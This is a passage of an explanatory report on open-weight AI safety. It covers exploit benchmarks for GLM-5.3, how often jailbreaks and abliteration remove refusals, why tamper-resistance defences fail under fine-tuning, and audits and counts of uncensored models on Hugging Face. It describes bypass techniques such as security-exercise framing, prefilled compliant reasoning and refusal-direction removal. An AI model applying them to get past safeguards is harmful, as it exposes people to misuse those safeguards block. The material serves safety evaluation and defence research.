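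In one test reported in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), each model had to turn a known bug in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into a complete working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Another test required taking full control of a program's execution in open-source software. GLM-5.3 scored 4% on 100 tasks and Mythos Preview 6%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test, so the hacking ability that CAISI found in GLM-5.2 did not extend to these harder tasks.

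Anthropic's researchers also tried the model in more open-ended sessions. In a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found several unknown bugs in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, a run that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

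CAISI and Z.ai also tested GLM-5.3 on the V8 benchmark, ExploitBench, and got very different numbers. Vonk reports CAISI's figures, which come from its September assessment, and Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's figures for Reuters.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | Score of that model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 12.2% | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.7% |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% |
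| CAISI | 61.1% | Best US result | 100% |

Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Three independent attempts with a 12.2% chance each would succeed at least once about 32% of the time, so retrying alone can't account for CAISI's 61.1%. Partial credit and differences in set-up must explain much of the rest. The comparison models also differ, which is why GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to the best in one row and well behind in the others. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US models on a combined measure, and also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

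GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests when asked directly. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk gives the results by method, with 50 runs of each. Telling the model it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time, writing the beginning of its reasoning as though it had already decided to comply worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time.

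The 100% figure applies to the simulated test, and the edited model still refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests elsewhere. It showed no loss on science questions, which is some evidence that the edit preserved its capabilities, but having it write exploits would be a more direct check. The edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Running the model is a bigger obstacle for casual users, since it has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and needs data-centre hardware.

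Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from an argument for keeping weights private. This is a fair reason to read Anthropic's word "lax" with some caution, but CAISI, which doesn't sell models, also describes a highly capable model.

GLM-5.3 also shows that training after pretraining can add a great deal of ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's harder exploitation test, and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking had almost no effect, but it trained a finished model on a narrow set of puzzles, whereas Z.ai scaled up its whole post-training programme. An outsider with enough money and data could presumably do something similar to a downloaded model, though this would be a very different undertaking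 from a $1,200 edit.

### Testing a model without its refusals

Removing refusals raises a model's score where refusals had lowered it, as they had on gpt-oss's biology questions. It adds nothing where the model already attempts the task or lacks the skill. In each case, the edited model is roughly as capable as the original would be if it attempted the task, minus any damage from the edit. A developer who measures the original model's ability before release can therefore learn most of what a cheap removal would make available to others.

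OpenAI measured the capability of gpt-oss without refusals by training a copy to stop refusing and testing the copy. A refusal rate doesn't measure capability, and if the model had been free to refuse during the test, it would have appeared to know nothing about biological threats. Jailbreaking a model during the test can also understate its capability, because some jailbreaks cause errors on questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. Training a copy avoids both problems and costs little compared with training the original model.

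A model can become more capable after release than its developer's tests showed. Web access improved gpt-oss's biology scores, and later users will connect a model's weights to better tools than any developer could test at release. Someone may also train the model further. Developers therefore need some margin between the ability they measure and the level they would consider too dangerous to publish. Nobody has established how large that margin should be, and the cases of gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 suggest very different answers.

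OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that other open-weight models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little risk. That argument was reasonable for one release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, a series of small increases in risk can lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to release in a single step. OpenAI's researchers warn of this and recommend considering a model's absolute level of risk as well as the amount it adds.

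## Experiments on defences built into the weights

Publishing a capable model would be less risky if its safeguards survived changes to the weights. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and have proposed dozens of ways to achieve it. Most of the defences that outsiders have tested failed when someone trained the model for longer or changed it in a way the designers had not planned for. Models pretrained on data with dangerous material filtered out have withstood much more fine-tuning, but they can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

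### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse with its current weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, teaches it to refuse with the weights it would have after an attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain the procedure. At each training step, TAR simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run, measures how strongly the resulting model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. If θ stands for the weights, TAR minimises

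L(θ) = H(attack(θ)) + λR(θ)

averaged over many simulated attacks. H measures how harmful the model is after the attack, R measures how much ordinary ability the defence has cost, and λ sets the balance between them. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models, each simulated attack lasted 4 to 16 steps. Longer simulations make the defence more expensive, while a real attacker can take as many steps as they like.

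Another method, SEAM, is designed so that fine-tuning away a model's refusals also damages the model. Fine-tuning calculates a gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposing directions. In a model with only two weights, suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for harmful text and (−0.8, 0.6) for ordinary text. Moving the weights by (−0.1, 0) reduces the error on harmful text by about 0.1 but raises the error on ordinary text by about 0.08.

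### Disrupting harmful representations

RepNoise and circuit breakers alter the internal activations that harmful text produces. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), RepNoise pushes these activations towards random noise so that fine-tuning has less useful structure to build on.

Circuit breakers are LoRA add-ons at several layers, trained to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged and to turn those for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). This should scramble the model's processing of harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* cites an earlier comparison in which circuit breaking was the most tamper-resistant method, but also notes that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer have consistently undone existing techniques.

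### Spreading or disguising the refusal signal

Abliteration usually depends on finding a refusal direction, so some defences make the direction less important or harder to find. Young summarises the results that these defences' developers claim. Extended-refusal training spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. Abliteration lowered refusals by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in undefended models. A second approach removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of direction-removal attacks from 53% to 10%.

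*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that interferes with the attacker's measurement of the refusal signal but leaves the signal itself unchanged. The method finds neurons that have little effect on the model's output and makes them add signals perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction in the usual way then gets a misleading estimate. Young reports that this cut the success rate of an attack with the Heretic tool on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. The method requires no fine-tuning of the base model, so a developer could apply it to each new release with little effort.

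*Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that people will remove the refusals. According to Young, its defence makes the modified model answer most hazardous requests with false information. An attacker would then have to find out which answers are wrong, which is hard for the novices who need the most help.

### Early re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

In 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Zloczower and colleagues report that small changes to the attack, such as a new random seed or different training software, overturned the conclusions of the original papers. A defence that depends on the random seed offers little protection, since an attacker can run the attack again with a different seed.

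Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defence in independent tests lasted only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the reversals that Qi, Wei and colleagues found.

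### TamperBench

Papers on tamper resistance have used different attacks and measurements, so their results are hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

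This limit matters because an attack can make a model both compliant and useless. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which is harmful fine-tuning that borrows ideas from jailbreak prompts, averaged 0.84 and was the most damaging attack on 14 models. Standard harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. Three other kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Disturbing the model's internal representations while it ran did less damage to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness. In preliminary tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter versions.

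Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had already defended. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives vague or unconvincing answers a lower score, so part of TAR's apparent safety may come from weaker answers.

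Circuit breakers and the version trained to withstand removal of the refusal direction showed no clear improvement over the undefended model, even though the second defence had done well against the attack it was designed for.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. Their main measure was average harmfulness across the malicious attacks.

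- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- TAR lowered the score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine left harmfulness at 0.70 or more on the Llama models and reduced their MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about what guessing among ten options would achieve.

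Some defences did much better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings for this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the two tuned defences. Booster might therefore help a user whose training data happens to contain a few harmful examples, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove refusals.

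### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They applied each of six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, passing through the data three times. They did this at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs.

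All 72 models ended more harmful than they started, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The average is more informative than the count, because even a tiny increase would have counted as a failure. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

The defences did slow some attacks. VAA, which gives extra attention to the safety examples a model handles worst, kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr 7B model throughout. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. The study tested six defences but not RepNoise or TAR, so it doesn't show how those two respond to longer training.

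### Why defences pass their own tests

A developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose any change to the weights. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed 15 defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some make refusals stable against small disturbances, but this gives no guarantee once the weights have changed more. RepNoise scrambles the harmful representations a model has when the defence is applied, but later training can build new ones. TAR prepares the model for a short simulated attack. SEAM depends on a link between harmful and ordinary learning, but nothing maintains that link after release.

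Attackers can get past these limits by fine-tuning for longer or by using a different kind of attack. Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration against defences designed to resist fine-tuning. They also built a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the BeaverTails test. The Vaccine defence trains refusals to survive disturbances to the model's activations.

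| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART gave the best protection against abliteration but none against fine-tuning. TAR was the best single defence against fine-tuning but left the model vulnerable to abliteration. Combining them gave some protection against both attacks, but each still succeeded on a large share of requests.

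The abliteration figures probably overstate how often a single edited model would answer harmfully, because an attack counted as successful if any of up to 96 edited versions did so. TAR's figure is also uncertain, because in another experiment in the same paper, abliteration succeeded against TAR only 26% of the time on the same model and test, though it reached 62% on AdvBench. TAR again made the model much less capable, scoring 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

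Newer defences against abliteration may have a similar weakness. Young points out that defences built around estimating a direction could lose their value if attackers stop using a direction, and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation already works without one. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, tabulates the attacks that earlier papers used to test their defences. Readers need this information to interpret a defence's reported success rate.

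Some defences also rule out the most obvious attack by assumption. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small set of safety-critical weights by methods such as freezing or encryption. It assumes that attackers will not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, because doing so requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may deter casual users, but freezing is only a setting in training software, and anyone with the full weights can turn it off.

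### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

These defences all try to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent models from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, removing documents related to biological threats from some of the training sets.

The filter first searches each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. A document with two or more of them goes to a small language model, which estimates whether the text contains the unwanted knowledge. Most documents never reach this second stage, so the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes everything the word search catches, about 8% of the main pretraining documents, including a lot of harmless biology.

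The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the same researchers' post-training defences could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker has to teach these models the material because they contain little hidden knowledge to uncover.

Still, 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the text used to train these models. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how hard it would be for attackers to get the data. The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it scored 50% on a four-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The experiment does not show how much filtering a much larger model would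 need, especially if it can learn more from each document.

### What filtering can't prevent

The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers included the relevant information in the prompt. Circuit breakers helped prevent this in unmodified models, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. This is a serious limitation for models that can search the web. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a field may be worse at finding and using the right sources, as human novices are, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

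Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can leave a model with lasting gaps in its knowledge of whole areas of science, but that it works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering biology texts would therefore not stop someone from making an uncensored model that writes scams or hate speech. Hacking is especially difficult to filter for because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

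The details of the filter matter too. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI screened gpt-oss's pretraining data with filters from GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues treat this as a case of ineffective filtering, though developers rarely publish enough about their filters to explain why one works and another doesn't. A developer may also discover a failure only after pretraining and have to start again.

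Evidence from specialised biology models is also mixed. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering the training data of protein models selectively removed targeted abilities, but that the removal did not necessarily last under fine-tuning. These models learn mainly from biological data and are smaller than leading language models, so they are easier to retrain. The 10,000-step figure may therefore not apply to other kinds of models.

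### Tampering tests before release

No known safeguard reliably survives tampering, so developers need to know what their models can do without safeguards. Tse and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release.

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

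The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says its release decision drew on a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the model's worst-case abilities and on tests by four outside organisations. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company tested versions of the model whose refusals had been suppressed on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a smaller model that the company released two weeks later.

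The company concluded that neither model added material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. However, the model cards include no scores for the versions with suppressed refusals, so readers can't judge how thoroughly the company removed the refusals or how close the models came to a dangerous level. OpenAI published much more detail about gpt-oss, including the tests on which its modified model beat its competitors.

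On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced that its next model would at first be available only through the company's own service, and that it would release the weights the following week, after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The delay meant that the company could still change or withdraw the model if the testers found a serious problem.

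## Tests of the modified models people download

Laboratory experiments show what a careful researcher can do to a model, but most people who want an uncensored model download one made by a stranger, who may have botched the edit or never checked whether it worked. The few studies that test such files find that the deliberately uncensored ones usually answer most harmful requests, though files with similar labels differ widely. The usual ways of counting refusals are also less reliable on edited models.

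### Twenty uncensored models and five originals

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five originals. The modified models complied in part or in full with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

A script picked the 20 models from 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that Sokhansanj had found by searching for words such as "uncensored". It kept models that people can run locally, ranked each family's models by number of parameters with a bonus for recent releases, and took the top ones. This favours large models. The smallest in the sample has 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion. Fifteen of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names, so the average mostly reflects that technique, sometimes combined with fine-tuning.

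Size made little difference within the sample. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of many larger ones, and a copy quantized to 5 bits ranked second. But a sample of 20 models from mixed families is too small and varied to rule out a moderate effect of size. With only 50 prompts, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

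The most compliant model, XortronCriminalComputingConfig, is a merge. It refused less often than one of its uncensored parents, BlackSheep-24B, which was also in the sample. Models that combined abliteration with further fine-tuning also ranked near the top for compliance.

The gap between 80.0% and 19.2% is not a strict before-and-after comparison because, judging by their names, only four of the modified models have their exact original among the five controls. One control, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled version of Qwen, complied with 39% of the prompts. Without it, the controls' average would be about 14%.

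The choice of prompts also raised the unmodified models' score. Sokhansanj avoided the standard public test sets, in case uploaders had trained on them, and included prompts about conduct that European or Chinese rules restrict. Some of the prompts based on Chinese rules, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, are harmless by most other countries' standards, and unmodified models often answered such prompts. Average compliance with plainly harmful instructions rose from about zero to over 75% after modification, though that category contains only three prompts. Compliance rose least for requests for biased content.

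10a Labs reports Sokhansanj's result for uncensored models as 74.1%, which appears to come from the preprint. The figure in the October 2025 journal article is 80.0%. Changing the judge model could easily move the rate by six points, because the candidate judges differed by far more than that in how often they matched Sokhansanj's own labels. Both figures are far above the 19.2% for the original models.

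### Public edits compared with a researcher's own

Young included eight abliterated models by other uploaders in the November 2026 comparison of older and newer releases. WildGuard, the judge model, labelled 6.4% of their responses to 972 harmful prompts as refusals. Four of the eight refused less often than Young's best edit of the same original model. Another uploader's version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, while Young's best edit refused 14.0%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%.

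The four uploaders had changed their models more than Young had in the best edits. Young measured this by taking each original model's answers to harmless questions and checking how likely the edited model was to write the same words. Each token was on average 8% to 14% less likely in the four public versions than in the originals, compared with 4% to 6% in Young's best edits. The public versions' average scores on five capability tests still stayed within a percentage point of the originals'. Young had rejected any edit that changed the first token of harmless answers too much, but the uploaders did not have to apply that limit.

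This is direct evidence that laboratory tests can underestimate how thoroughly refusals have been removed from models the public can already download. Young's edits of Olmo-3.1-32B left about a tenth of its refusals to harmful prompts in place, but a version that refuses almost nothing was available for download. However, eight files are a small sample, and the people who upload modified versions of these particular models may be more skilled than most.

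The people who make these modified models also vary in skill. Another public edit of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the default settings of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, refused 26.4% of the prompts. Someone choosing between two abliterated versions of the same model could therefore get one that refuses about one prompt in 70 or one that refuses about one in four.

### Fine-tunes with other aims

Many popular fine-tunes fall between an uncensored model and an ordinary one. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests involving malware, copyright infringement, and unfair or dangerous software. They sorted the responses into refusals, refusals with harmless information, answers with a warning, and direct answers.

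Three families of fine-tuned models, Dolphin, OpenHermes and Hermes, were generally more harmful than the models they are based on, which include Llama. The makers of Dolphin and OpenHermes used training data without refusals, and Nous Research says it trains Hermes to follow instructions without declining on moral grounds. All three still often gave warnings or harmless alternatives. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that some of the original safety training survived, or that a few cautious examples got past the data filters. By contrast, Perplexity's fine-tunes of Llama 3 and 3.1 behaved much like the originals.

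These models are old, but the comparison shows that a fine-tune can lose part of its safety training and keep the rest. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), Han and Takahashi at NICT, a Japanese government research institute, examined newer fine-tunes. They chose well-documented models from Hugging Face, including some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. They used ten sets of prompts, five on general harm and five on cyber misuse, to score the models from 0 (least safe) to 100 (safest).

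The table shows how each model's scores differ from those of the original, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Model | General safety | Cyber safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained-only Llama-3.2-1B | −17.5 | −34.5 |
| Aegis (conversation, trained on content-safety data) | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | −5.7 | +4.3 |
| Code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| CyberXP (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +16.2 |
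| Abliterated (refusal removal) | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| APIGen (calling software functions) | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Vikhr (step-by-step reasoning) | +6.2 | +11.6 |

The average loss across the eight models is 4.9 points for general safety and 4.8 for cyber safety. But the first row is the model Meta started from, before any safety training, not a derivative of the original. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points for general safety and 0.6 for cyber safety. One model became safer on the general tests, and four did on the cyber tests.

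Results for four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B were just as mixed. A programming model lost 13.5 points of general safety, while one trained on harmful data lost only 2.7. A third model, trained to use software tools, gained 18.5 points, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by 29.7. It refused more requests overall but was no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

### Labels that promise too much

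A model's name or card is a poor guide to its behavior. In Sokhansanj's test, the "Uncensored" version of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen complied more than the original but ranked in the lower half of the modified models. (The article says "unmodified", which must be a slip, because any score above the original's 39% would beat all five controls.) Uncensored versions of Llama were also among the least compliant.

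A model's card can also make it sound safer than it is. Aegis, the Llama fine-tune that lost the most safety in the NICT audit, was trained on a content-safety dataset, and its card mentions content safety. A company that chose it for that reason could get a model much less safe than Meta's original.

The abliterated Llama's loss of 1.9 points is harder to interpret. The edit may have had little effect, but the audit was also poorly suited to detecting one. The original model scored only 55.8 for general safety, so it had less safety to lose than a model that refuses nearly everything. Every model also ran with a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which people who download a model can leave out. A small model may also misunderstand a request and look safe because its answer is useless.

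The audit's three judge models all gave the same label to only 22.4% of the responses. If each had chosen between "refused" and "complied" by coin toss, all three would have agreed 25% of the time. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions, so it must have been even lower on the open-ended requests that matter most here. Han and Takahashi used the majority label and describe their figures as directional. They also found labels that seemed to contradict the text, such as a response marked as harmful that opens with an apology and a refusal.

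The choice of judge also affected their main result. They built the audit to test a patch that strengthens a safety direction in the weights, whereas abliteration removes one. The patch raised the eight models' average general-safety score by 8.5 points when responses were scored by the judges' majority label. When they used one judge at a time on the same responses, the apparent gain sometimes became a loss. Differences of a few points between fine-tunes are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

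### Three harm rates from the same 100 responses

Even reliable judges can produce different rates if they use different criteria. Suppose Larkspur-8B-uncensored, the invented model, gives these responses to 100 harmful requests. A tick means the scoring method counts the response as a safety failure.

| Response | Number | No stock refusal phrase | Not a refusal, by judge model | Harmful content, by judge model |
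| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declines and gives no help | 20 | | | |
| Gives harmful help but adds "I cannot condone this" | 25 | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives harmful help without a disclaimer | 35 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rambles and gives no harmful help | 20 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| "Harm" rate | 100 | 55% | 80% | 60% |

Each of the three scorers is correct by its own rule. Phrase matching counts the 25 disclaimers as refusals, and the refusal judge counts the 20 rambling replies as compliance. If an expert tried to use the 60 harmful answers, only some might work, which would give a fourth rate.

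Young's data show the same effect of disclaimers in real models. On the eight public releases, phrase matching counted 22.9% of responses as refusals, while the judge counted 6.4%. The extra "refusals" came largely from long answers. Across Young's own edited models, the two methods nearly matched on responses that ended naturally, at 51.2% and 52.4%. On responses that hit the length limit, phrase matching counted 29.1% as refusals and the judge about 11%. Young attributes this gap to safety warnings, which often appear late in long answers that otherwise comply.

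In the four larger pairs, agreement between phrase matching and WildGuard, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.73 on the originals to 0.40 on Young's edited models. On the public releases it was only 0.18. Kappa exaggerates that last drop because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly all responses get the same label. The two methods gave the same label to 92% of responses from the originals, 72% from the edited models and 79% from the public releases. Phrase matching is less dependable after editing, but by this simpler measure agreement was lower on Young's edited models than on the public releases.

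WildGuard may be wrong when the two methods disagree. Young had no human labels, and cites one hand check in which a judge model also mistook answers with disclaimers for refusals. WildGuard agreed well with a second judge model (kappa 0.82), but both models could make the same mistakes.

The best human check comes from Al-Kaswan and colleagues, three of whom independently labelled 1,000 responses. Their agreement score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, though they sometimes overlooked a short warning inside a long answer. The automatic classifier they trained on these labels reached a kappa of about 0.82 on responses it had not seen. Sokhansanj's 300 hand labels came from one person but are more relevant to uncensored models, because most of the models in that test were modified.

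### The original's own refusal rate

A high compliance rate doesn't show that an uploader removed anything, because some original models refuse very little. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested unmodified models on the same 300 harmful requests and found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.67%, Gemma 2 9B with 12% and Mistral 7B with 91%. If someone uploaded uncensored versions of all three and each complied with 95%, the increases would be about 94, 83 and 4 percentage points, so the modification would have made little difference to Mistral's compliance.

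Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a more recent and more capable example. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI gave the unmodified model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. A researcher who tested only an abliterated copy on those tasks and found no refusals would be wrong to blame the person who edited it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, so an attacker who wanted the best open-weight model for such hacking tasks did not need an uncensored one.

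GLM-5.2 refused none of those tasks, but it may still refuse other requests. Dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes, and a model may attempt them while declining openly criminal requests.

Compliance also depends on the subject of the request. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. Subject accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, and the choice of model for 15%. An uncensored model tested on surveillance would therefore look less safe than an identical one tested on trafficking.

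A fair test gives the same prompts to each modified model and its own original. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does this with models whose safeguards its researchers removed themselves. On dangerous biology questions, the originals typically complied less than 5% of the time and the modified versions up to 95%. The original Llama 3.3 70B complied far more often than the rest of its family, so a family average would have been the wrong baseline for it. Young's comparison also meets this standard, but Sokhansanj's does so for only a few models.

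### Downloads, long tasks and other languages

All these averages give each model equal weight, however many people download it. Suppose one uncensored model complies with 90% of harmful requests and has 1,000 downloads, while another complies with 60% and has 99,000. Their simple average is 75%, but weighting by downloads lowers it to 60.3%. Sokhansanj's census found that a few accounts supply most downloads of uncensored models, so a weighted average, which nobody seems to have published, could be quite a bit higher or lower than 80.0%.

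The tests also consist mainly of single requests. Young cut off every response at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and about two-thirds of the edited models' non-refusals reached that limit. A model that starts to comply might still go wrong or stop helping later. The researchers did not ask the uploaded models to do long projects, such as breaking into a network over several hours, where a small loss of reliability at each step could matter more than willingness. OpenAI and Anthropic have run demanding hacking tests on versions they modified themselves, but those results don't show how well a hobbyist's 4-bit copy would do.

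All 50 of Sokhansanj's prompts are in English, including those about Chinese law. Fine-tuning experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a model that loses its refusals in English also loses them in Chinese and French, so English tests probably detect most deliberate removal. They are a weaker measure of how much an edit changed a model's behaviour in other languages, because the original model may have refused less in those languages.

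## Counts of uncensored models on public hubs

Three censuses of uncensored models on Hugging Face give totals between 8,608 and 12,360, but they count different things. In the two that count copies separately, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the entries are compressed or repackaged versions of other models. The most detailed census found 3,471 originals. People began producing originals much faster after November 2025, when the Heretic tool automated abliteration, but other causes probably contributed to the increase.

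### Three ways to find them

Uploaders don't label their models consistently, so each census starts with a broad search and then filters the results. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and cards for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". A script removed other kinds of AI model, such as image generators, but did not check whether the remaining ones were uncensored. This left 8,608 repositories (Hugging Face pages with their own model files) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

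*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the relationships between models to find uncensored ones. Makers don't always say that a model is uncensored, but they may name the model it came from or the data used to train it. For example, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful content.

Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models, mostly through keyword searches, and linked each one to its parent models and datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored, then trained a neural network to label the rest. The network turns each model's description into a list of numbers and combines it with those of its neighbours:

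h′(v) = Σ α(v,u) W h(u)

Here h(u) is the list for neighbour u, W is a learned matrix, and α(v,u) is u's weight in the new list for model v. A model with a vague description can therefore get the label "uncensored" because of related models. The network gave that label to 11,598 models, using data up to July 2025.

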